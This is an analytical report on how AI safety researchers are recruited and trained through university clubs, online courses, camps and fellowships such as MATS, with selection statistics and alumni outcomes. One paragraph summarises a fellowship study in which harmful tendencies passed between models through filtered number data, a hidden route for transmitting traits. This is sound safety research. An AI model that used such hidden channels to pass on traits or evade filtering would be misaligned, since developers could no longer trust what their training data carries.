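None of these estimates shows how many people can do frontier safety work independently, without someone else choosing the question and checking each step. Frontier safety work means safety work on the most capable current AI models, or directly relevant to them. In the earlier worked example, doubling the number of juniors nearly doubles the headcount but adds no teams.

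McAleese looked at one sign of how uneven researchers are. He fitted a formula called Lotka's law to posts on the Alignment Forum:

number of people with X posts = C ÷ X^2.3

Here C is the number of people with one post. With C at 80, about 16 people have two posts and 6 have three. McAleese concluded that doubling the number of researchers would double the field's output, because the numbers of prolific and unprolific researchers would rise together. That follows only if newcomers resemble existing researchers. When most arrivals are beginners, C can double while the number of prolific researchers hardly changes, at least for some years. A count of posts is also a poor measure of quality, as McAleese partly recognised when he warned that more posts need not mean faster progress.

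Better data would have to follow individuals over time. If the fellowships identified each participant by the same anonymous code across programs, someone could count each person only once and find out what they were doing one, three and five years later, including those who left the field. Employers could record how many months each new hire needed before running a project without close supervision, and how many juniors each senior researcher could supervise at once. AI companies could publish how many safety staff they have at each level of seniority, which would also fill the largest gap in the current counts.

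Those records would still depend on managers' opinions of their own staff. As a check, experienced outside researchers could judge a sample of projects with the names removed, and the supervisors could say separately who had chosen each research question. The survey should also record who had access to leading models and enough computing power, because even capable researchers may be unable to do frontier work without them.

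## How university clubs, courses and outreach find people

An application form shows what an applicant has studied and finished, and how well they write about it. A student who has run a weekly reading group with that applicant for a year also knows whether they came during exam season, changed their mind when someone found a flaw in their argument, and did the dull jobs they had promised to do. A manager with little time to supervise a beginner would like to know all of this, but can check almost none of it on a form.

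To find and develop future researchers, a club or course has to take in many people, spend little on each, give them small pieces of real work, keep them long enough for others to see how well they do it, and recommend the best to someone more senior. Established scientists don't need this process because they already have a record to judge.

### What months of watching can show

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* collects accounts of careers that began through clubs, courses and outreach. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, met someone at a small retreat who offered him work as a teaching assistant at Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. Redwood then took him on as an intern, and by the time he graduated, someone he had got to know there had offered him a job. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, says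 that students in Harvard's AI safety club kept reminding him to apply for things. He later ran the club. Ryan Kidd was a fellow at MATS when he sent one of its organisers a document on how he would improve the programme. The organisers invited him to join them, and he now directs it.

Application forms don't usually record whether someone can learn a course fast enough to teach it, or can see what is wrong with a programme and write it down. But Asya Bergal, who collected the accounts, says she cherry-picked them to some extent, so they show how the route can work but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

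A second round of selection can greatly increase the share of selected students who could do good research. Suppose 50 of 1,050 students could do good research, and a selector reading forms accepts 60 per cent of those 50 and 10 per cent of the other 1,000. Of the 130 students accepted, 30 (23 per cent) could do good research. Club organisers then watch the 130 for some months and recommend 80 per cent of those 30 and 10 per cent of the rest. Of the 34 students they recommend, 24 (71 per cent) could do good research.

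This works only if the organisers notice something the selector missed. If both favour people who talk fluently about AI risk, the organisers will miss many of the same 100 mistakes.

### University groups

Some clubs start small. When Wu arrived at Harvard, seven to ten people met each week in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. The club that followed ran an introductory reading group and retreats with professionals. At one retreat, another student, Adam Kaufman, got talking to the head of Redwood Research, and he thinks the conversation probably led to his current job there.

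Kairos supports many of these clubs through a programme called Pathfinder. Open Philanthropy used to fund them itself but handed over most of that work in 2025, saying that organisers needed more active help than it had given. Under the terms in Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, each group gets $500 to start with and later a budget that its organisers draft with a mentor. The money covers expenses such as meals and rooms, and only some graduate students are paid for their time. Mentors have typically run a group for at least a year, according to Pathfinder Fellowship's *Apply as a Mentor*. According to the listing *Pathfinder Fellowship*, organisers also get career advice from people at METR, MATS and CAISI (the US government's AI testing centre), which gives them a direct link to possible employers.

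Kairos reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Funding has grown faster. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* records that Open Philanthropy granted Kairos $886,285 in October 2024 for its work with AI safety groups. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $50 million over two years to all of Kairos's work, including SPAR and a series of workshops for about 30 people each.

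Clubs still exist mainly where a willing founder happened to enrol. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a Kairos-funded project to find founders, counts groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Its organisers believe that capable founders are already studying at the other 63. Some have never thought of starting a group, some are busy with other ambitious plans, and some are put off by public speaking and becoming "the AI safety person" on campus. The initiative asks people to refer any such students they know, even those unlikely to agree, and is considering doing some of the early organising for founders.

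A club still depends on its founder after it has started. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that university groups can greatly increase how many students enter the field, but can easily fall apart without strong organisers. When organisers graduate, the club loses what they knew about its younger members unless they have passed it on.

### Courses, camps and hackathons

Online courses reach far more people than clubs do, but organizers monitor each person less closely. BlueDot Impact trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. Admission has not always been very selective. For its 2022 alignment course, BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. At the time, it could not tell who did the reading or came to the sessions. Discussion leaders could report attendance on a form afterwards, but some ignored it. A course run this way may teach people, but it does very little to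 identify promising researchers.

BlueDot later began recording attendance and the reading each student finished, and breaking up poorly attended groups. It also recruited paid discussion leaders who each take five to ten groups. Someone who has led several groups through the same material can compare students across groups, which a first-time volunteer cannot do.

The 2022 course has the best follow-up of any of these programmes, because BlueDot looked up everyone it had admitted, not just those who kept in touch. It judged that 18 of the 342 people admitted were working on AI safety when they applied. By early 2024 the number was 123. Of the 105 who had started since applying, 85 had said on their application forms that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believes that most of them would be doing something else without the course.

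At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20. The lower figure includes people who were already on their way, and the higher one leaves out any value from speeding them up or improving their work. BlueDot made both judgements about its own course, but even if it was wrong about half of the 20, £15,000 for an additional worker would be cheap.

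BlueDot Impact's later claims are harder to check. In a profile written when it had trained over 7,000 people, it says that "hundreds" of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. McAleese's 2025 count found only about 70 technical safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Unless most of the graduates are at the institute, either McAleese missed many people or many of the graduates at the two companies don't work in safety.

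AI Safety Camp requires more work from its participants. They spend several weeks in small teams, each under a research lead, and each team writes up its findings. One edition had 130 participants in 26 projects, an average of five per project, so teammates could see how each other worked. The organisers commissioned Arb Research, a research consultancy, to find out how many participants became researchers because of the camp. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin disclose that Arb's directors had attended the camp.

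The estimated share of AI Safety Camp participants who became researchers because of the camp depends heavily on assumptions about those who did not reply to the survey. If the camp converted none of them, the share is 4 out of 249, or 1.6 per cent. Arb also traced the careers of 101 participants. It considered 7.9 per cent the most reasonable of its estimates, and put the likely rate for future camps at 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence. For a camp of 130, that means roughly 7 to 13 new researchers. The organisers proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, so each new researcher would cost between $5,000 and $46,000. AI Safety Camp published an early result of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher while appealing for money.

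The camp was close to shutting when it made that appeal. One commenter suspected that Open Philanthropy had withheld funding because of a camp leader's public stances. Eli Rose, who led Open Philanthropy's recruiting and training team, replied that the leadership's part in protests against AI had not been a factor in the decision. The camp found enough money elsewhere to continue, and *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists 29 November 2026 as the deadline for its next round of team applications.

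Hackathons take the least time. Larkin also lists one that Apart Research scheduled for 6 to 8 November 2026, on the alignment of swarms of AI agents. In a weekend, a newcomer can produce work that a researcher can judge in a few minutes, which is more than most reading groups require. But entrants often work in teams, so a judge may not know who had the idea, and a weekend is too short to show whether a newcomer would keep going once the project stopped being fun.

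### Summer programmes for school students

SPARC, ESPR (the European Summer Program on Rationality) and the Atlas Fellowship have looked for talented people even earlier, by teaching gifted school students about reasoning and related subjects. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, attended ESPR at 17 or 18. He says it gave him ideas about ambition and clear thinking, and his first personal ties to people in the movement. He still expected to go into finance. He accepted a job at Anthropic only after involvement with a student group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships, so it is unclear how much ESPR influenced his decision.

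Some people who entered the field wish they had started younger. Respondents to a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at a median age of 20, but on average thought 16 would have been best for them. This is a weak argument for recruiting 16-year-olds, because the survey did not include people who heard the ideas at 16 and disliked them.

Bergal thinks the possibility of very powerful AI arriving soon counts somewhat against programmes for school students, who take the longest to become useful. She thinks it counts much less against university clubs, because she has seen some students do useful work within a year of getting involved.

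### What people say brought them in

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey is the most detailed study of how people enter the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, a very high rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Respondents could claim $200 or have it donated. Advisers had picked the invitees as people they expected to have especially valuable careers in "longtermist" work, which aims to protect the long-term future. Many worked on AI, but others worked on biosecurity or building the effective altruism movement, and some were undecided.

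Open Philanthropy asked respondents for their "origin story", meaning how each became "a person who pursues or might potentially pursue longtermist priority work", and how they first learned about effective altruism or related ideas. Someone they knew played a part in 36 per cent of these first encounters, but no single person was responsible for more than two. Only 4 per cent of respondents first came across the ideas in a class at school or university.

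In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), respondents who listed the few things that had influenced them most named effective altruism groups far more often than any of the other 33 influences Open Philanthropy looked for. University groups accounted for 64 per cent of the benefit that respondents attributed to groups of all kinds, and groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for 44 per cent. These shares rose to 76 and 53 per cent when Rose gave more weight to the respondents whom advisers considered to have the most valuable careers.

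Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people, including AI company employees, staff of safety organisations and promising students. It asked them to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. The table compares the results with those of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which anyone in the effective altruism movement could answer.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result for groups |
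|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 217 invited people | The few largest influences, unprompted | More mentions than any other listed influence |
| Rethink Priorities, 2020 | Roughly ten times as many, open to all | Largest influences on one's ability to do good, from a list | 26% chose groups |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 329 people, invited ad hoc | Four main influences on one's career, unprompted | 25% named a university group |

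In the 2023 survey, 80,000 Hours came second with 20 per cent, followed by effective altruism conferences with 12 per cent and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of taking the danger from AI seriously, with 11 per cent. ESPR, the Atlas Fellowship and the online course that became BlueDot each got about 2 per cent, or five to seven people. These low shares don't necessarily mean the three programmes are ineffective. A summer school takes few students, and they need years to reach the kind of job that gets them into such a survey.

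The agreement between the surveys is some evidence that groups matter, but they all start from people who are still around. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, describes the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories". If ten people in the field credit a club that had 50 members and ten credit a club that had 1,000, the first club did far better, but they would score the same in the survey. The survey also wouldn't show that a club's manner had put off a hundred good students, because none of them would have been invited to take it.

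People who join an AI safety club are more interested in AI safety than those who don't, and some would have entered the field without the club, even if they sincerely credit it. Open Philanthropy ran the 2023 survey, which gave respondents a reason to think of groups it funded, and some respondents worked for organisations that recruit and train people. *Where do MATS alumni go?* similarly warns that engaged and successful graduates were more likely to reply to MATS's alumni survey.

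Kairos searched its past records and found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, checking each by hand. It calls this count conservative, and it may be. But Kairos, too, gives no total number of participants, so the share who took such jobs can't be calculated. SPAR alone expects to take more than 500 participants in its current round.

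Any programme that turns people away can run a better test, which is to compare applicants who only just missed a place with those who only just got in. BlueDot rejected 108 applicants in 2022. It could look up what the borderline applicants on each side have done since, and the difference would be a fair estimate of the course's effect. This would take a few days' work.

### Where the baseball comparison fails

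Reading groups don't produce results that can be compared across students, so organisers judge students by what they say in discussion, and are likely to think a student's judgement is good when it matches their own. Kaufman made most of his close friends in the Harvard club. Such friendships can keep a student in the field through a difficult year, but they also make it harder to disagree openly, and an organiser may then mistake agreement for ability.

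Many employers add to the problem by asking candidates to agree with their mission. Kairos and Constellation say that non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, but five or fewer who have "strong mission alignment", enough knowledge of AI safety and general competence. They argue that a programme manager who doesn't share the mission will miss opportunities that someone who does would see. That is plausible for a person who chooses whom to invite to a conference, but agreement is a worse criterion for choosing researchers, because their most useful contribution may be to show that the field is wrong about something.

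Of all club activities, running the club gives the clearest measure of performance, because organisers can see whether people return each week and must keep to a budget. Many respondents to the 2020 survey had founded or run the group they credited, and some said this was why it had affected them so much. Clubs may therefore be better at finding capable organisers than at finding researchers. Yet Kairos and Constellation say that the vast majority of Pathfinder's organisers still want research careers.

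A student organiser whose best member leaves for MATS gets nothing in return except perhaps thanks, whereas a major-league baseball club gains directly when one of its farm players turns out well. Kairos does gain, since successful alumni help it raise money, but so do all the other programmes that taught the same person. Holton points out that many people go on from AI Safety Camp to MATS, so nobody can cleanly compare what the two spend per researcher. If three programmes each spend $20,000 on the same person, each can report producing a researcher for $20,000, although the field spent $60,000 in total.

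University clubs also can't control where their members go on to work. One commenter on Bergal's post argued that, loosely speaking, earlier efforts to recruit people worried about AI led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so may have done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames recruitment for those companies must also credit it with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risks. She added that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that a few more recruits will hardly speed it up. Her second point is stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing what would have happened without the earlier recruitment.

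Programmes mostly share references by word of mouth, and Kairos and Constellation say that promising people regularly get missed as a result. Kairos is testing a shared database, Talent Commons, in which programmes and employers can record what they know about participants and applicants who consent. Candidates can read everything on their own profile, add to it or withdraw. This would help a good student whose organiser has no influential contacts. It would also make later assessments less independent of earlier ones, since a selector who has read an unfavourable note will find it hard to judge the person afresh.

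Word of mouth also favours people at a few universities. Four universities dominated the 2020 survey, partly because their groups were older, as Rose noted, and partly because the advisers chose people they already knew. Even so, a student at one of the 63 leading American universities without a group has no organiser to recommend them. The Seeding Initiative's list of priorities includes large state universities and two historically Black institutions, Howard and Spelman. Groups there would widen the search, though mostly among selective colleges.

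The students bear most of the risk. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, said the resources put into each participant at one 2022 workshop were "kind of absurd", and that he took this as a sign that it was worth it for him in particular to think about the subject. Such attention is persuasive, and a 19-year-old may find it hard to distinguish from pressure. Another commenter on Bergal's post had met dozens of people who seemed pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests.

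A reply to that comment said Kairos words its decision emails to nudge people whose strengths may lie elsewhere towards other options, without discouraging those who would read too much into one rejection. But Kairos also reports that its most promising participants now start doing useful work in 5 to 9 months, rather than the 1 to 3 years it once expected, and cites students who drop out of university as an example. It calls such moves "highly risky" and treats the speed as a reason to invest more in students. The estimate covers only the participants Kairos rates highest, around the top tenth in SPAR and the top third in Pathfinder. A student outside that group who drops out because of this estimate may be left without a degree or a job in the field a year later.

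## How research fellowships select and train people, and what becomes of them

Research fellowships are the last step before a job on the standard route, and the selective ones turn away nearly everyone who applies.

Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that he was one of five participants in its pilot. All five came from the Cambridge course that became BlueDot, and they did two-month projects after a part-time reading group. For summer 2026, MATS had room for about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, and more than 2,200 people applied.

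### One cycle at MATS

MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the fellowship's own data from five cohorts, gives the fullest account of how any fellowship chooses people. Its commentary sometimes contradicts its tables, which are more reliable.

In the summer 2026 round, applicants first described their background and picked from five tracks: empirical research, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, and computing infrastructure. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the rest against written criteria. For the empirical track, by far the largest, the grade was:

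score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS based half of the technical score on machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent on software engineering and 20 per cent on mathematics. It multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience bore directly on their proposed work, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. On a ten-point scale, an applicant rated 8 on everything would score 8 overall with direct experience but 6.4 with distant experience, which is a steep penalty for a good physicist who wants to change fields.

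MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers left after each cut.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Got a test, interview or ranking from a mentor | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 9% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 6% |

About 600 applicants reached the mentors because of their scores. Some qualified in other ways, such as with an outstanding result on a standard coding test.

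Applying takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant to the previous round reported spending 22 hours: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on the coding test and three on a work test. The applicant also provided two references and did not receive an offer. If the average applicant in summer 2026 spent only ten hours, applicants together spent about eleven working years competing for 126 places.

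Mentors make the final choice. Those who study the internals of models look for mathematics and research skill, while those who work on controlling or overseeing AI systems look for software engineering and soft skills. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helps more than any other kind, which favours people who already know somebody in the field.

*MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which MATS picks advisers, the advisers pick mentors, the mentors pick fellows, and the fellows often pick their own projects. MATS relies on this chain because its staff don't claim to be experts in every branch of research. MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent for winter 2026.

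Kidd told the podcast that he chose the committee of advisers from the experts Coefficient Giving would have consulted about grants. The host, Jacob Haimes, was uneasy about a programme choosing its mentors with its funder in mind. Kidd replied that MATS has not consulted Coefficient Giving on these decisions for at least two and a half years, and that some other funders are choosier about topics. His reply answers the charge of interference, but the same few dozen people's opinions are still likely to decide both which research gets grants and which research newcomers learn to do.

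Each MATS fellow has a mentor for the science and a research manager from the MATS staff, who helps with planning and obstacles to save the mentor time. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the median mentor estimated that research management had gained them four productive hours, let them get 10 per cent more done and was worth $3,000 to them. These are busy mentors' guesses about a service they got for free, and the benefit they describe is modest.

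Fellows present their results at the end and can apply for an extension to continue for some months. The extra time can help them publish, since few twelve-week projects become a published paper by the last day. Over 60 per cent of that winter's fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle when the programme finished. Fellows also leave with a reference from their mentor. Kidd thinks these references are a large part of why alumni who start organisations can raise money, since funders often ask the best-known researchers for advice.

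### How the other programmes differ

| Programme | Time | Pay | Whom it selects, and how | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Twelve weeks, full-time, in person | Stipend | Central scoring, then ranking by mentors | Mentor and research manager |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months, full-time | $3,850 a week in the US | Technical people, including some from outside AI | Anthropic researchers |
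| SPAR | Three months, part-time, remote | None | Essay and interview for a particular project | Mentor with a project already defined |
| Astra | About six months, full-time, Bay Area | Funded | Separate tracks for research and field-building | Mentor |
| GovAI | Three months | Stipend | Early-career people and professionals new to AI governance | Supervisor for a governance project |

Anthropic's programme is the most expensive of those here that publish their terms. According to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, each American fellow gets the weekly stipend plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, that is about $65,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing, not counting mentors' time. SPAR doesn't pay its participants and lets them continue their jobs or degrees, so it can take more than 500 in one round.

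Anthropic's fellowship has tracks in safety, security, reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems. The last two train people who make models more capable, so counting every Anthropic fellow as an "AI safety fellow" gives too high a total. Anthropic also runs a separate paid residency for established technical leaders.

OpenAI's similar programme runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) lists a stipend, computing support, mentors from OpenAI and desks at Constellation, which also runs Astra. Applicants need references but no particular degree, and each fellow must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. OpenAI's fellows get no access to the company's internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and public interfaces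 that any customer can use. Fellows at leading AI companies therefore learn to do research with the companies' staff, but mostly not on the unreleased models where some of the hardest safety problems first appear.

GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, has a looser format. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that some fellows extended their earlier work while others took up new subjects. The *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* gives as much weight to making connections as to the project. This makes sense for policy work, because researchers who don't know any regulators can do little with a good idea about regulation.

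*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post on the EA Forum, sorts the programmes by how ready an applicant should be. It places MATS, Astra and the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships in the top stage, and SPAR, ARENA, AI Safety Camp and GovAI one stage below. The post describes its placements as partly "vibes based", and GovAI's seems doubtful, since that programme is partly aimed at established professionals.

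### What a 3 per cent acceptance rate can achieve

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, although nobody had published the underlying count when that claim appeared in spring 2026. A low rate is not proof of a high standard, since it depends on who bothers to apply. A commenter on *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* recalled that the camp admitted about 80 per cent in 2018, when hardly anyone applied who was not already serious about the subject. MATS received 1,184 completed applications for its sixth cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (That is less than double. Most of the twentyfold growth that Transformer reported must have come earlier, unless Transformer counted something else.)

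How good the accepted people are depends on the acceptance rate and on how well the programme can judge them. Suppose that its assessment correlates at r with later performance, and that both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the programme accepts the top share p, its cut-off lies z standard deviations above the average applicant. The people above the cut-off have an average assessment of φ(z)/p standard deviations above the mean, where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. Only a fraction r of that lead carries over to performance:

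average lead of those accepted = r × φ(z) ÷ p

If a fellowship accepts 3 per cent of applicants (p = 0.03), z is 1.88 and φ(z) is 0.068, so φ(z)/p is 2.27. If assessment predicted performance perfectly, the accepted group would perform 2.27 standard deviations above the average applicant. If the correlation between assessment and performance (r) were 0.5, the group would perform 1.13 standard deviations above the average.

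The table applies this to 2,000 applicants for 60 places. The last column shows how many of the 60 applicants who would have performed best get in.

| Correlation r | Average lead of those accepted | Of the 60 best, accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 1.59 | 21 |
| 1.0 | 2.27 | 60 |

At 0.5, the programme accepts only 12 of the 60 best applicants, and about one in ten of the people it accepts would do worse than the average applicant. This is still much better than a lottery, which would accept about two of the best 60. The people chosen by lottery would be no better, on average, than applicants overall.

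Applicants just below the cutoff are nearly as good as the fellows. At r = 0.5, the last person accepted and the first person rejected are both expected to perform 0.94 standard deviations above the average applicant. If the programme doubled in size, the second 60 fellows would average 0.85, compared with 1.13 for the first 60. So a rejection from one of these programmes is weak evidence about the applicant, and a programme that found enough mentors to expand would lose little in average quality.

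I would treat a correlation of 0.5 as a fair guess rather than a measurement. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' application data with their mentors' later ratings. The application data explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Taking square roots gives correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. The true values could easily be lower, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows and the formula was tested on the same people it was fitted to. But the sample contains only people whom MATS accepted, who are more alike than applicants in general, and that pushes the correlation down.

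Mentors' ratings are also an imprecise measure. Mentors score fellows on technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to it, but fellows who score high on one usually score high on the others, so the four scores may mostly reflect a single overall impression. Reviews of fellows' research plans agree only weakly with the mentors' ratings.

First impressions of junior researchers are unreliable. One senior researcher re-rated 60 junior people in AI safety whose promise they had judged earlier. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. Of the two people who turned out best, one had at first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average.

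MATS's coding test shows how hard it is to judge a selection test from data on accepted applicants alone. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* tests the finding that applicants with high scores were more likely to get in, but that their mentors did not then rate them more highly. The finding held in three cohorts, and the unnamed analyst recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone accepted with a poor coding score must have had something else to recommend them, such as an excellent paper. The weak coders among those accepted will therefore tend to be strong in other ways, and the test can look useless even if it would predict performance quite well among all 2,200 applicants.

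However, MATS's main selection score seems to have rejected some people whom mentors would have wanted. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports on 14 people who reached the mentors because of their coding scores. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 who had only just qualified by the usual route. These numbers are tiny, and being ranked by a mentor is not the same as doing good research. The main score also failed to predict how 87 applicants did on a work test that Anthropic had designed, though these applicants had all scored well already.

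A strong applicant can try elsewhere. If one of the best 60 has a 20 per cent chance at each of four programmes, and the four make their mistakes independently, the chance of at least one offer is 59 per cent:

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

The real chance is lower, because all four will read the same CV and may ring the same referees. Many people also reapply. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26 per cent, had applied before. They did better than first-timers, mostly because more of them cleared the early stages. But applying repeatedly takes time and money, and the people who can most easily apply three times are not necessarily the best researchers.

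Programmes could address this at almost no cost by telling people who narrowly missed a place that they had met the standard, or by letting them skip the first round at a similar programme. Applicants can't tell from a form rejection how close they came.

Some programmes reject nearly everyone and still leave places unfilled, because they admit by a fixed standard instead of filling a fixed number of places. A programme with room for 25 and only 15 applicants above the bar takes 15. The arithmetic above suggests that the sixteenth applicant would have been about as good as the fifteenth, so a small gap in scores is a poor reason to leave a place empty. But each fellow also takes up a mentor's time, and MATS doesn't pay its mentors and can't make them accept anyone they don't want. If a mentor would rather spend those hours on their own research, leaving the place empty may be sensible, and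 more applicants or another stipend won't fill it.

The other defence of a high bar is that exceptional people matter more than the average. Some organisers expect the best three participants in a group of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 put together. If they are right, missing one of the best applicants matters much more than giving the fifteenth place to the wrong person. A selector with r = 0.5 misses most of the best, so anyone who holds this view should want to take more people, or at least to test more of them on real work.

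### What fellows work on

Fellowships' project lists are a rough guide to what the next generation of researchers will know how to do, because each project is one that a senior researcher thinks is worth months of a junior researcher's time. Pranjal Garg read many of these lists while applying for places, mostly without success. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg gathered the projects and mentor streams published by MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and Pivotal (a London fellowship) and labelled each with its research themes to see where the field was concentrating its effort. One of the themes is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a model performs inside.

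A simple count of listings would mostly reflect SPAR, which lists each of its 130 or more projects separately, while a single MATS stream can contain several. The sample also leaves out the companies' own fellowships and GovAI's, which would add policy work. One person assigned the labels. The listings show what mentors offered, which may differ from what fellows chose or finished.

Of the 126 people who got offers from MATS in summer 2026, 107 had ticked the empirical track, 36 theory, 20 technical governance, 17 policy and strategy, and 6 computing infrastructure. (Applicants could tick several.) MATS made offers to 6.4 per cent of applicants who ticked the empirical track and 3.8 per cent of those who ticked policy and strategy. It has been broadening, though, and its *Stream overview* for winter 2026 also includes biosecurity, computer security, forecasting, and founding new organisations.

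Fellowships emphasize experiments partly because a newcomer can train a small model, change something and measure the result in three months. Anthropic describes one such project by its fellows, on what they call subliminal learning. The fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, although the numbers contained no reference to owls. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the fellows carefully filtered the data, but only when both models had started from the same base model.

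That result matters to any company that trains new models on the output of old ones, and it came out of a fellowship that lasted a few months. A theory of what it would mean for an AI system to have goals would be much harder to develop in that time. If a field trains most of its people through short fellowships, it will probably get many experimenters, and it may need another way to produce people who work on one hard question for five years.

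### Where alumni go

MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 now work on AI safety and that 10 per cent have founded AI safety organisations. One of these is Apollo Research, whose founder, Hobbhahn, has said it would not exist without MATS. Founders create jobs for other people, so a few organisations like Apollo could matter more to the field than all the individual placements.

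Other programmes report similar rates. LASR Labs, a London programme, says 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a European policy fellowship, reports 70 per cent (58 of 83). According to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the company's announcement, over 80 per cent of the first cohort produced papers and more than 40 per cent joined Anthropic full-time. For those who joined, the four-month fellowship was in effect a job trial, and some of them may now work on something other than safety.

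These percentages can't be used to rank the programmes. Programmes count their alumni at different times after the fellowship ends, and they differ over whether a doctorate, a grant or another fellowship counts as work in the field. Chris Clay has made the best attempt at a common standard, covering 647 alumni of nine fellowships. It also suggests that roughly 80 per cent stay in the field, though Clay gives several reasons not to rely on the number.

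*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports that 21.5 per cent of the alumni it covers had done at least one other fellowship.

| Programme | Alumni | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

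People who attend several programmes tend to do MATS last and ERA, a Cambridge fellowship, in between. Thirteen people moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Among the governance programmes, GovAI and ERA share as many people as MATS and SPAR do, though GovAI and ERA are both much smaller than MATS.

So the average person in Clay's data took at least 1.2 fellowship places, close to the 1.25 assumed in the earlier calculation of how many newcomers the programmes supply.

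### What would have happened anyway

A programme that picks the strongest 6 per cent of a keen applicant pool should have a high placement rate even if it teaches them nothing. The rate therefore doesn't measure counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. A placement adds a researcher to the field only if the person would not have found such a job otherwise and the employer would not have hired someone else just as good.

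Suppose a hypothetical programme has 100 fellows, 80 of whom work in AI safety 18 months after they applied. If 60 of those would have done so without the programme, it brought in 20. If employers would have filled half of those 20 posts with equally good people, the field gains ten researchers. The programme could therefore accurately report 80, 20 or 10 per cent, depending on whether it counts the fellows working in the field, those it brought in, or the field's net gain.

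But the programme may also have got the other 60 into work six months sooner, a gain of up to 30 years of labour in total. MATS puts most weight on this effect, and its stated aim is to get strong people into the field faster, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. The programme also saves employers work, since they can treat a place at MATS as a first round of screening.

MATS's 2024 alumni study asked whether alumni would have published their work without the programme. Of those who replied, 78 per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Another 10 per cent said that MATS had sped up publication by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. The first figure is weaker evidence of MATS's effect because it includes "possibly" answers. Also, only 46 per cent of alumni responded. If none of the others would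 have said the same, the 78 per cent falls to 36 per cent of all alumni. MATS has said that an updated analysis is coming.

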